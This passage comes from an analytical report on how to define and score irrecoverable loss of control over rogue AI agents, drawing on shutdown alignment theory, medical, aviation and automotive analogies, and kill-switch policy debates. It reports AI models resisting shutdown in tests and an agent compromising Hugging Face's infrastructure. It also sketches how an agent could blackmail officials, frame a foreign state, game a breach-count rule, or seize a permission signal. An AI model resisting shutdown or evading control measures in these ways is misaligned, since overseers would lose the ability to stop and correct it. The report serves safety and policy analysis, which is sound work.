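Carey and Everitt compare this with shutdown alignment, which requires a system to shut down when it should, regardless of what people ask. A chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests can still be shutdown aligned if it has worked out what the user really values. Such a system may benefit people without leaving them in control. They show this by supposing that the user now only wants the chatbot to obey, which lowers the user's expected utility to −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

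That example belongs to a more general test, Alex Turner's non-obstruction. A system passes if, after each change in people's values and behaviour, people do at least as well with it as they would if it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that a system passes for every change that leaves people's vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. They also prove that in some circumstances a system can be shutdown aligned only if it lets people give accurate instructions and follows them, at least on distribution. This second proof covers a system that is cautious, is unsure of people's values, can reliably bring about its own shutdown, and does not shut down every time.

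None of the three earlier design methods that Carey and Everitt analyse is sure to produce an instructable system without strong assumptions. Utility indifference gives the system a compensating reward if people shut it down, so it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown, but it may still build subagents that refuse to stop. Causal indifference makes the system prepare for a shutdown request without trying to influence whether one comes, but nothing ensures that it will keep people properly informed. The third method has the system learn people's preferences and act on them, so it may ignore an instruction when it has misjudged those preferences. Their own algorithm imposes the three conditions directly. It works whenever some policy can satisfy them, but it needs an accurate measure of what people value, and the main reason for wanting an off switch is that developers may get this measure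 wrong.

A counterfactual definition needs only their obedience condition, with p in place of certainty. It deliberately leaves out vigilance, which concerns whether people would ask for a shutdown when they should. Caution overlaps with the cost limit B, since both deal with shutdowns that would do too much damage.

### "Permanent" and "irreversible" in the definition of death

Doctors and philosophers have long disputed whether "irreversible" means that people cannot reverse something or only that they will not. A US model statute of 1980, quoted in *Defining Death Anew*, treats a person as dead after "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", or of all brain functions. Some organ donors die after doctors withdraw life support at the request of the patient or family. Once circulation has stopped, the doctors wait two to ten minutes, depending on the hospital and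 country, before they declare death and surgeons remove the organs. When doctors declare death, resuscitation might still restart the circulation, but nobody will attempt it.

James Bernat, a neurologist, distinguishes irreversible from permanent loss of a function. A loss is irreversible if no known technology can restore the function, whatever anyone intends. A loss is permanent if the function will not return on its own and nobody will restore it. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* points out that every irreversible loss is also permanent. A permanent loss can still be reversible, because it may depend on a decision not to act.

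In *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues (2011) call for a moratorium on the practice and draw on several critics of Bernat. One of them, Don Marquis, imagines that Joe collapses beside Fred, a physician who could revive him but refuses because Joe is a rival. Joe's loss of circulation is permanent. If that made it irreversible, Joe would have been dead as soon as he collapsed, so Fred would have done nothing wrong by refusing to resuscitate him.

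Marquis also compares "reversible" with "fragile". It would be wrong to smash someone's china, but that doesn't make the china less fragile. Similarly, a duty not to resuscitate a patient doesn't make the patient's condition irreversible. Robert Truog adds that on Bernat's approach, patients in identical physical states could be alive or dead depending on what others plan to do.

Bernat, replying in *The Debate over Death Determination in DCD*, grants that these donors are not unequivocally dead until the loss is irreversible. He argues that permanence is still a valid stand-in for irreversibility, because a body without circulation soon becomes impossible to revive. Medical opinion has since moved further toward his view. In *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 40 experts from 18 countries, who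 agreed to define death as the permanent absence of brain function. Procaccio and colleagues, who include Bernat, see this as a reason to revise laws that still refer to irreversibility.

An outcome definition of lost control covers losses that are permanent in Bernat's sense, at least up to its time limit, while a counterfactual definition covers losses that are irreversible. Bernat's defence of using permanence as a stand-in for irreversibility doesn't carry over well to AI. It works for organ donors because a permanent loss becomes irreversible within minutes. An AI agent that nobody stops might spread beyond reach in an afternoon, or it might stay in one data centre for ten years, where anyone with the right key could switch it off. Until analysts know how quickly the chance of recovery disappears, they can't treat a loss that people choose not to reverse as one they cannot reverse.

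Another problem is that people can declare a loss permanent and then make it so. Some transplant teams restart circulation in part of a donor's body to preserve the organs. Procaccio and colleagues surveyed experts, who agreed that these teams must block blood flow to the brain so that its loss of function stays permanent. Doctors have ethical reasons for this, but a similar rule for AI would be easy to abuse. A government could declare a loss of control permanent, then make that true by withdrawing its responders.

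Alan Shewmon has proposed the term "passing away" for death that requires only a permanent loss, and "deanimation" for death that requires an irreversible one. *When are you dead enough to be a donor?* objects that doctors rarely need the stricter concept. But AI risk analysts need both. They need to know how many losses of control people will never reverse in order to estimate the expected harm. Whether better shutdown technology would help depends on how many of those losses people could have reversed.

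### Could and would in the four-response case

If people use all four responses in the four-response case, the chance that they never regain control is 0.098. But suppose that after the first three fail, there is only a 20% chance that a government would order the wide network disconnection, because it would cost $50 billion. The disconnection works 60% of the time when ordered, so the chance that a government orders it and it works is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The chance that people never regain control then rises to 0.245 × (1 − 0.12), or about 0.216.

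The table divides up the 0.245 chance that the first three responses fail.

| After three failures | Chance | Do people regain control? | Could they have regained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection ordered, and it works | 0.029 | Yes | Yes |
| Disconnection ordered, and it fails | 0.020 | No | No |
| Not ordered, but it would have worked | 0.118 | No | Yes |
| Not ordered, and it would have failed | 0.078 | No | No |

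The probability of irrecoverable loss of control is 0.098 under a counterfactual definition, which totals the rows in which people could not have regained control. It is 0.216 under an outcome definition with a 90-day limit, which also includes the 0.118 chance that people leave a working response unused. The counterfactual definition therefore excludes more than half of the probability that the outcome definition counts.

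The calculation assumes that the government is no better than chance at picking the cases in which disconnection would work. The chance of never regaining control would be 0.196 if it picked only cases in which disconnection would work, and 0.245 if it picked only cases in which disconnection would fail. The counterfactual figure would be 0.098 either way.

The same improvement can also change the two figures by very different amounts. If engineers raised the disconnection's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.90, the counterfactual figure would fall from 0.098 to about 0.025. The chance that people never regain control would fall only from 0.216 to 0.201, because the government would still leave the disconnection unused four times in five. If the government instead became willing to order it four times in five, and its chance of success stayed at 0.60, the chance that people never regain control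 would fall from 0.216 to 0.127, while the counterfactual figure would stay at 0.098.

In the prognosis form, the choice can change whether a case counts as irrecoverable. When the facility shutdowns fail on day 14, people could still regain control with a probability of 0.60 if they tried. If the government has only a one in twenty chance of ordering the disconnection, the probability that people will regain control is 0.03. With p at 0.05, the loss is recoverable under a counterfactual definition but irrecoverable under one that allows for what people are likely to do.

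People who are reluctant to act can also lose the ability to regain control while they wait. Suppose nobody orders the disconnection on day 14, and the agent keeps spreading until the chance that disconnection would fail has risen from 0.40 to 0.80. No single event marks the change, so assessors using a counterfactual definition need to repeat the assessment at fixed intervals, for example every 90 days for as long as control is lost. They have to judge whether an attempt that nobody has made would work, and evidence for that is harder to find than a date in a log.

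The counterfactual figure depends on why the government would refuse to give the order. If it would refuse because of the $50 billion cost, the figure is 0.098. If it would have given the order every time but the agent blackmails or deceives ministers into refusing four times in five, those refusals are part of the system's reaction, and the counterfactual figure is 0.216 as well. An agent has good reason to make such refusals look like ordinary political caution, so assessors who can't establish the cause should report the range from 0.098 to 0.216.

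## Scoring partial control

Suppose responders halt 990 of a rogue agent's 1,000 copies and cannot find the other ten. Whether they have regained control depends on how many surviving copies the definition allows, which a limit on time or cost doesn't specify. This question didn't arise in the four-response case because each response was assumed to succeed or fail completely, but real responses will often succeed only in part.

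### Four cases

Partial control can take several forms:

- Ten copies of an agent survive on machines that nobody can find at any price.
- An AI system that runs a regional power grid keeps overloading the lines. Engineers can switch it off but cannot correct it, and running the grid by hand costs $100 million a day.
- An agent on a satellite ignores every command to stop, but ground stations block all its transmissions.
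- A ministry holds the only working shutdown keys for an agent that is breaking into other people's computers, and leaves it running.

The table applies the three types of definition to these cases, with limits of 30 days and $1 billion. The counterfactual definition uses only the 30-day limit. All three require containment of every copy, and the named people include the ministry.

| Case | Time limit | Cost limit | Counterfactual | What would change the result |
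|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies survive | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable | Allowing ten copies to remain |
| Grid system halted but not corrected | Recovered | Irrecoverable | Recoverable | Naming correction as the function |
| Satellite agent contained but running | Recovered | Recovered | Recoverable | Naming halting as the function |
| Only the ministry can stop the agent | Irrecoverable | Undecided | Recoverable | Leaving the ministry off the list |

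Each change in the last column makes all three definitions agree. If ten copies may remain, the first case is not irrecoverable under any of them. With each of the other changes, the result is "irrecoverable" under all three. The result in these cases therefore depends less on the type of limit than on which function, people and copies the definition specifies.

The cost limit works best for the grid. Engineers can switch the system off in a minute, but leaving it off for a 30-day holding period costs $3 billion, and people who can't afford to use an off switch don't have much control. Naming correction as the function would also cover this case, but the definition would then be too broad. If a developer scrapped a faulty model because nobody could repair it, that would count as an irrecoverable loss of control, even though nobody runs the model.

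The definitions disagree about the ministry's agent because the ministry could stop it but doesn't try. Control is relative to who holds it, so whether it counts as lost also depends on whether the ministry is on the list. Sole control of a powerful system by one body may be dangerous, but an analyst should count that danger separately from the danger of a system that nobody can stop.

### Why a count needs a threshold

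Chin and colleagues observe that control is not binary. Counting losses of control treats it as binary, because each case either adds one to the total or doesn't. Analysts could count fractions instead, scoring the agent with ten surviving copies as 0.01 of a loss, but then a hundred such incidents would add up to one complete loss, even if none of them did much damage.

A threshold avoids this, but it separates cases that are almost identical. If the definition allows 1% of 1,000 copies to survive, ten survivors count as a recovery and eleven do not. Assessors can reduce this problem by publishing the number of survivors with the verdict, but they still need a cutoff to count events.

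### Surviving copies

A threshold of 1% sounds strict, but it may achieve little if the survivors can multiply. If ten copies remain and their number doubles every five days, then after t days there are

n(t) = 10 × 2^(t/5).

The number returns to 1,000 when 2^(t/5) = 100, which gives t = 5 × log₂(100), or about 33 days. If the court-ordered facility shutdowns in the four-response case left ten copies running on day 14, the agent would be back to 1,000 copies by day 47. It would have about 5,900 by day 60, when the wide network disconnection takes effect.

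A holding period catches some of these relapses. Suppose the definition allows up to 100 survivors. The ten copies would pass that limit after about 17 days, so the recovery would not count under a 30-day holding period but would count under a 14-day one. If the copies doubled only every 30 days, they would take 100 days to reach the limit, and even the 30-day period would be too short.

A threshold on the share of copies needs a condition on growth as well. Assessors could record a recovery only if the number of running copies stays below the threshold throughout the holding period and is no higher at the end than at the start. If the copies double every five days, responders would have to remove about 13% of them every day to keep the number level. A recovery that depends on constant effort is fragile, so assessors should also report the removal rate.

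A share can also mislead because the agent can change the total. Suppose 1,000 copies are running on machines that nobody can reach, and the agent starts another 99,000 on machines that the developer can easily shut down. Once the developer does so, 99% of the copies have stopped, but the original 1,000 are still running. In the Brown University scenario, responders could not calculate the share because nobody has a full list of what the agent can reach.

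It is safer to set the threshold as an absolute number of running copies, with a second limit on the computing power they use. Ten copies in a large data centre might do far more than 990 on home computers.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall every copy afterwards. If control means being able to halt or contain every copy, each release is an irrecoverable loss of control under all three types of definition, because a recall would fail regardless of the time limit, the budget, or when people attempted it.

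Starting the 30-day period at an alarm only delays this result. Eventually one user's copy will do something it shouldn't and somebody will report it, but thousands of other copies will still be running thirty days later. An analyst who used this definition would mostly be counting model releases. If developers released 200 models in a year and one agent escaped from its operator, the total would approach 201.

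The literal reading does capture a real loss, since the developer can no longer correct every copy. That is a good reason to record irreversible releases separately. But most copies are still under someone's control, because the person running each one can close the program.

One fix is to count a release as loss of control only when a copy operates harmfully. This excludes files that sit unused on a disk, but it also counts misuse as loss of control. A fraudster who uses a downloaded model to write phishing emails is doing harm with a system that obeys every instruction. Like SB 53's wording, this criterion also applies only after harm has occurred, so it can't be used to predict harm.

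A second repair is to require that the system operate outside anyone's control, in line with the 2025 Safety Report's wording. This would exclude the fraudster's copy but include an agent that kept running after its operator tried to stop it. However, assessors may find a harmful agent without finding its operator, and so be unable to tell whether someone could switch it off. They could treat the agent as outside anyone's control if no operator came forward or could be traced within a stated period, and reopen the case if one turned up later.

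The third repair is to count only copies that the developer holds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took this approach to shutdown. As Inside Global Tech describes the bill, developers would have had to build in the capability for a prompt "full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. The definition covered the training of the model, the model and its derivatives, but only those "controlled by the developer". A developer could therefore publish a model's weights and still meet the requirement.

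That was a sensible limit for a legal duty, since no developer can switch off a stranger's computer. As an end state in a risk model, the same limit would perversely leave the developer with fewer copies to stop as more escaped. If 400 of a developer's 1,000 copies escaped to outside machines, switching off the remaining 600 would count as a full shutdown. SB 1047 covered escapes separately by listing the theft, inadvertent release and escape of model weights as safety incidents, but a risk model that borrowed only the shutdown clause would miss them.

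The best of the three requirements is that the system operates outside anyone's control, provided the definition takes "the system" to mean the runaway agent and its descendants rather than the published model. Under that definition, responders can regain control by stopping the agent, even though its weights remain available.

Published weights still make an agent harder to stop. If it runs on its operator's own hardware and the operator has disappeared, nobody can revoke its access or ask the developer or deployer to shut it down. Only the last two responses in the four-response case remain. If each is as likely to succeed as before, the probability that control is still lost at 30 days rises from 0.245 to 0.50, and at 90 days from 0.098 to 0.20. The estimates of 0.50 and 0.20 are probably somewhat too high, because the original chances of success applied to agents that had already survived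 two attempts to stop them.

### Grading control of an aircraft

Aviation has a numerical rule for deciding when a pilot has lost control. James Wilborn and John Foster proposed it in 2004 after studying 24 sets of flight data from loss-of-control events. They defined five "envelopes", each setting limits on a pair of measurements.

| Envelope | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle between the wing and the oncoming air; sideways slip |
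| Unusual attitude | Bank, up to 45° either way; pitch, from 10° down to 25° up |
| Structural integrity | Load on the airframe; airspeed |
| Dynamic pitch control | Pitch projected one second ahead; the pilot's pitch command |
| Dynamic roll control | Bank projected one second ahead; the pilot's roll command |

A normal manoeuvre, even an aggressive one, rarely goes outside more than one envelope. Going outside two is borderline, and going outside three or more counts as loss of control. Wilborn and Foster called this a good working definition and did not derive the number three from theory.

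*Loss of Control in Flight*, by Macedo, Bidinotto and Bromfield, compares the envelope rule with pilots' judgement. Six test pilots flew a simulated Boeing 777 with faults such as a failed engine, a weakened elevator or ice on the wings. They rated each run on a standard ten-point scale, on which 10 means control was lost. Over 108 runs, the correlation between the pilots' ratings and the rule was 0.47, which the paper describes as weak to moderate. On a landing approach with ice, the pilots consistently judged that they had lost control, while the rule typically classed the aircraft as borderline.

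This is only weak evidence against the rule, because most runs were normal on both measures and the tasks kept the aircraft inside some of the envelopes by requiring pilots to hold it close to set angles and speeds. Another problem would matter more for AI. The limits assume an undamaged aircraft, but a pilot can lose control of an iced-up aircraft well within those limits. Similarly, limits chosen for an AI system with working monitors may be too generous once the monitors have failed.

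Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues write in *Aircraft Accident Prevention* that the rule helps investigators establish when control was lost, but can't identify weaknesses in an aircraft beforehand because it has no direct link to the mechanics of flight. They propose instead the "safe set", the largest part of the permitted envelope that the pilot can always keep the aircraft inside using the available controls. An aircraft inside the envelope but outside the safe set will leave the envelope whatever the pilot does.

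The concept of a safe set applies well to AI. Suppose an agent is still confined to one data centre, but it has obtained a password that will let it out and nobody can change the password in time. People have already lost the ability to keep it there. A counterfactual definition would count this as loss of control, but an outcome definition would not until the agent got out.

Neither method measures irrecoverability. In the NASA presentation *Aircraft Loss of Control*, Belcastro (2014) notes that a loss of control can be recoverable, and Kwatny and colleagues say the same of an aircraft that has left the safe set. An AI definition would still need a limit on the time or cost of recovery after the grade showed that control was lost. The time available may be short. According to the pilot-training firm APS Training, Wilborn and Foster found that in five of six airline accidents, the aircraft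 went from the first upset to loss of control in under ten seconds.

An AI version of the rule could set limits on several measurements, such as the number of copies outside approved facilities, the share of stop commands obeyed, unapproved credentials, spending, and the gap between the agent's own logs and independent records. The borderline category would be a useful warning, but counting breaches equally would not work. An aircraft's attitude, speed and lift are physically linked, so a serious upset such as a stall tends to breach several limits together. An AI agent with hidden copies worldwide might breach only one limit, while a badly configured but harmless agent breached three. An agent that knew the rule could also stop at two breaches to avoid a verdict of lost control. Uncontained copies should therefore be enough on their own for that verdict.

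### Grading control of a car

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, grades control by how many people could avoid a harm. It defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. The US road-safety agency NHTSA lists the standard's classes as C0 ("controllable in general"), C1 ("simply controllable"), C2 ("normally controllable") and C3 ("difficult to control or uncontrollable"). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* reports that the standard defines C2 as at least 90% of drivers or other road users usually being able to avoid harm.

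Engineers combine this class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to determine how rigorous the design has to be, from level A up to level D. For a potentially fatal fault in a common driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D. NHTSA applied the method to systems that keep a car in its lane. For such a system shutting off without warning while also controlling the car's speed, the agency assigned level B when the driver was paying attention and level D when the driver was not, although the electronics and the fault were the same.

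The scale is uninformative when there is no driver. NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard for highly automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, so it put all of them in C3. A scale based on operators' reactions would also put every fast AI agent in the worst class, whether or not it had a good automatic shutdown.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading the car's automatic fallback instead, based on how often it brings the car to a safe state before a deadline, for a given type of fault in given conditions. The grade depends on the lower confidence bound of the success rate, so a few good tests can't earn a high grade. If an AI shutdown worked in all of 20 independent drills, the 95% lower bound would be only 86%. Passing 90% would take 29 successes in a row.

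They also compare the class a design is meant to achieve with the class that test results support in a particular setting. A car designed to pull onto the hard shoulder can't do so if the shoulder is blocked. A shutdown plan might likewise deserve a high grade in the AI developer's own data centre and a low one on a customer's machines, so each grade should state where it applies.

The idea of grading success within a deadline carries over to AI, and it closely resembles the probability of recovery in the template, but the 90% figure does not carry over. If one driver in ten fails to control a faulty car, that car may crash, but this doesn't create more faulty cars. If one operator in ten fails to stop a copy of a self-replicating agent, 100 of 1,000 copies survive, and if they double every five days, there are 1,000 again in about 17 days. Unlike a car, an agent may also learn from a shutdown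 drill and behave differently in the next one.

### Control that weakens before anyone loses it

People can lose part of their control without any incident. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe how control systems degrade over time. Organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and operators' understanding falls behind as the system changes. Several weaknesses can build up until some event exposes them together. Barrett and colleagues argue that investigators should then focus on how the organisation let its controls decay rather than on the triggering event.

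Suppose a company's trained responders leave and nobody updates the shutdown instructions. In the four-response case, revoking access and shutdown by the developer or deployer might each have a 0.10 chance of success instead of 0.30. The chance that control is still lost after 30 days would then rise from 0.245 to 0.405 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). An outcome definition would not reflect this change, because no agent has escaped. A counterfactual assessment would show it only if somebody repeated the assessment after the responders left.

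Barrett and colleagues recommend regular performance audits and formal reviews whenever a system changes, because both can reveal weaknesses before control is lost. They offer no scale for turning the findings into a grade. Their framework also focuses on a simple control loop and does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or no single controller, where surviving copies cause the most trouble.

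An audit finding should change the estimated probability of an irrecoverable loss of control but should not be counted as a loss. Otherwise the total would include minor problems such as expired passwords and late paperwork. Barrett and colleagues also treat the absence of audits as a warning sign, so if a company stops auditing its shutdown procedures, analysts should raise their estimate rather than keep using the last good result.

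## Scoring contested attempts at shutdown

In the four-response case, people carry out each response and it either works or fails. Real shutdowns can also stall because somebody objects. A company may refuse to switch off a profitable system, its customers may demand the system back, or a court may suspend a shutdown order. The system keeps running in each case, but only some of these cases show that people cannot stop it.

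### What counts as an attempt

An attempt starts when someone with authority over a response carries it out, or orders others to, with the aim of restoring the named function. A senator's public call for a shutdown isn't an attempt, because nobody has to act on it.

A successful shutdown can count no matter who began it, provided the named people can keep the agent contained, but a failed attempt should count only if someone with authority ordered it. If a technician unplugs a rogue agent's servers without permission and the agent stays contained, people have regained control. If unplugging them doesn't work, the failure is weak evidence of what the developer or the courts could have done.

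The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the House of Representatives, shows what a well-specified order could look like. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had complied, and the department would then verify this by audit, remote data or inspection. Assessors should require a similar outside check, because a system that had compromised the company's computers could send the confirmation itself.

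A shutdown attempt has failed if the people carrying it out have finished or given up and the system is still outside its limits. If they gave up, the record should include the reason. A failed attempt shows that the system is hard to stop if engineers ran out of ideas, but not if executives ended the attempt after a call from investors.

### Six ways to stall

Suppose an agent has escaped its limits, and only a shutdown by its operator could contain it within 30 days and for no more than $1 billion. The named people are the operator, US officials and US courts. The table shows the results if the agent is still running on day 30. In every row except the first, the shutdown would have worked if the operator had carried it out and kept the agent off.

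| Why the agent is still running | Time limit | Cost limit | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent defeats the shutdown | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable |
| The operator refuses | Irrecoverable | Undecided | Recoverable |
| Users persuade the operator to restore it | Irrecoverable | Undecided | Recoverable |
| A US court forbids the shutdown | Irrecoverable | Undecided | Recoverable |
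| A foreign state protects the data centre | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable | Irrecoverable |
| Officials disagree that control is lost, so nobody gives the order | Irrecoverable | Undecided | Recoverable |

The time limit gives the same result in every row, so it can't be used to identify the cause. The cost limit usually leaves the case undecided, because spending never reaches $1 billion. Under the counterfactual definition, the result for the foreign state depends on the list of named people. If the list included that state, its row would match the US court's.

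### When the system resists

Faisal (2026) reports in the news site Paktechstan that AI models have resisted shutdown in tests. The article's most recent example is DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which resisted in 40% of relevant cases when the Beijing firm Concordia AI tested it without added guardrails.

If a real agent resisted successfully, all three definitions would classify the loss as irrecoverable, but its resistance might look like someone else's. Colgan and colleagues list four ways in which the early responses to a rogue agent could fail: the developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, the developer may be unable to act, the agent may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Because a capable agent could cause any of these, Colgan and colleagues regard all four happening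 at once as something an adversarial system would try to arrange, rather than bad luck.

Failures with a common cause can coincide far more often than independent ones. Suppose each of four failures happens in one emergency in ten. If they were independent, all four would coincide in one emergency in 10,000. If an agent arranged all four in one emergency in twenty, the combination would be 500 times as likely, even though each failure could still happen in only one emergency in ten. When several parties refuse or fail together, assessors should therefore look for a common cause before they record several separate human decisions.

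The AI Kill Switch Act's list of covered incidents includes "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a system, but does not specify who must be interfering. The Act would therefore count interference by a disloyal employee the same way as interference by a deceptive AI agent.

### When the operator refuses

According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of RAND doubts that companies would use a shutdown switch even if they had one, because switching off a system would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue each day by obeying than it would pay in fines.

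Officials might then try to cut off the electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an agent escaped tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough. They would have to find the machines the agent was running on. Backup power on the site might then keep those machines running, as it did when data centres lost their grid connection in two recent events. The law is also unsettled on which authorities can order the cut. If private firms won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time.

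These conclusions are about speed and legality within one country. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware because officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly set aside legal obstacles. A definition should therefore state whether an unlawful response counts as available. If it does, US officials may have more control over such an agent than the white paper suggests. If only lawful responses count, Congress could change the verdict on the same agent by passing a law. Counting only lawful responses seems better for ordinary incidents, since few officials will plan to break the law.

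Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act has this weakness in their scenario. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The mid-sized firm running the rogue agent would probably earn too little to be covered. The developer of the base model might earn enough, but it has no operational control over the agent, so the department could end up giving its order to a company that cannot carry it out.

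### When users object

Users have already reversed one withdrawal of an AI model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model for most people, from ChatGPT without notice (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Many users protested. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it again by default.

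OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that business and education customers could use it in custom chatbots until 3 April.

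Even that did not switch the model off, because software developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface (API). In November 2026, OpenAI's developer pages still listed two versions as usable, with a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, despite the VentureBeat headline *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

None of this was a loss of control. Nobody had reported GPT-4o acting beyond its limits, so there was no alarm from which to measure a time limit. An assessor who mistakenly measured from 7 August 2025 would wrongly class the model as irrecoverable under a limit of 30 or 90 days, because the first withdrawal lasted five days, far short of a 30-day holding period, and the second began 190 days after the first. A counterfactual definition correctly classes the model as recoverable throughout, because OpenAI could have kept it off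 if it had been willing to disappoint its customers.

The episode is weak evidence about emergencies, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to please these users and no danger to weigh against doing so. But it shows that a fairly small group can get a shutdown reversed within days.

VentureBeat also reports a critic's view that GPT-4o was so good at catering to people that it led them to resist its retirement. If that is right, resistance by users is harder to separate from resistance by the system. The counterfactual test counts a shutdown attempt as failed if the system causes a change of mind. Read literally, the test would cover GPT-4o, but also any product that customers miss when it is withdrawn.

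A narrower rule would count the system's influence only if it deceived or threatened people, or changed its behaviour in response to the shutdown. Investigators could check conversation logs for signs of this, such as the model starting to urge users to complain. If they found none, they should attribute the resistance to the users.

### When nobody agrees on what is happening

People may also make no attempt because they haven't worked out that an AI system is responsible. RAND explored this in an exercise it ran four times, starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In each two-hour run, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

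The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who had launched it. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading worldwide and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

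The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They judged that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so blaming the wrong attacker could have ruled out the response they needed.

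They also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In all four runs they doubted that the United States could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale, and they wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest ones.

These results don't show how likely officials are to hesitate. Smith and colleagues changed the scenario slightly between runs and recorded what participants discussed, not how long they took to decide. Only 17 of the 50 participants took part as current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The finding that different suspects call for incompatible responses is more reliable, because it follows from the options themselves and came up in every run.

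The exercise exposes a gap in the rule that the clock starts at the alarm, defined as the first correct report that the system is acting beyond its limits. The first reports in this scenario described an attack without mentioning an AI system. If the clock started only when investigators identified the agents, an agent could gain a week by framing a foreign state. A better rule would start the clock at the first report of what the system did, even if the report blames someone else.

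In the four-response case, waiting a week to identify the culprit would raise the probability under a 7-day limit from 0.49 to 1. Under a 30-day limit, the probability would stay at 0.245, as long as the agent did not spread during that week.

In the same scenario, isolating a suspect data centre counts as an attempt, even if officials believe they are fighting terrorists, because it would contain the agent. Moving warships towards Taiwan does not count, so if officials did nothing else in the first week, scorers should record that nobody made an attempt, rather than that one failed.

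### The argument over mandatory kill switches

In autumn 2026, politicians and AI companies debated whether the law should require a way to switch AI systems off. Congressman Lieu had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and compromised the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Lieu argues that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026, on his website). In September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that kill switches might have to be mandatory. British peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national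 security*).

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". The government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo also thinks a single country's switch would be unworkable without the providers' cooperation, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*. But in October the government proposed a legal clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over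 foreign AI firms* (2026).

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026) that as more institutions rely on AI, cutting off AI's computing power will also stop their legitimate work. If an agent spread like a computer worm, people would have to interrupt the copies on every device at once. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposes calls to slow AI development and considers market incentives and legal liability the best safeguards.

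People disagree about this partly because they have different events in mind. Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. A legal duty could help a great deal with a system on its operator's own servers, where the main obstacle is an operator who won't act, but much less with an agent that has already spread to machines in several countries.

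The AI Kill Switch Act would also miss some local incidents. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others. The breach at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee in late November.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests to Hall that data-centre chips could stop working unless they receive a permission signal every minute. If the authorities had to keep agreeing to send the signal, a deadlock could stop the agent, whereas with an ordinary switch a deadlock leaves it running. However, a disagreement or a broken transmitter could also shut down hospitals' AI systems unnecessarily. An agent that gained control of the signal could keep itself running, so assessors would have to score the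 security of the transmitter as well as that of the chips.

### Three rules for contested cases

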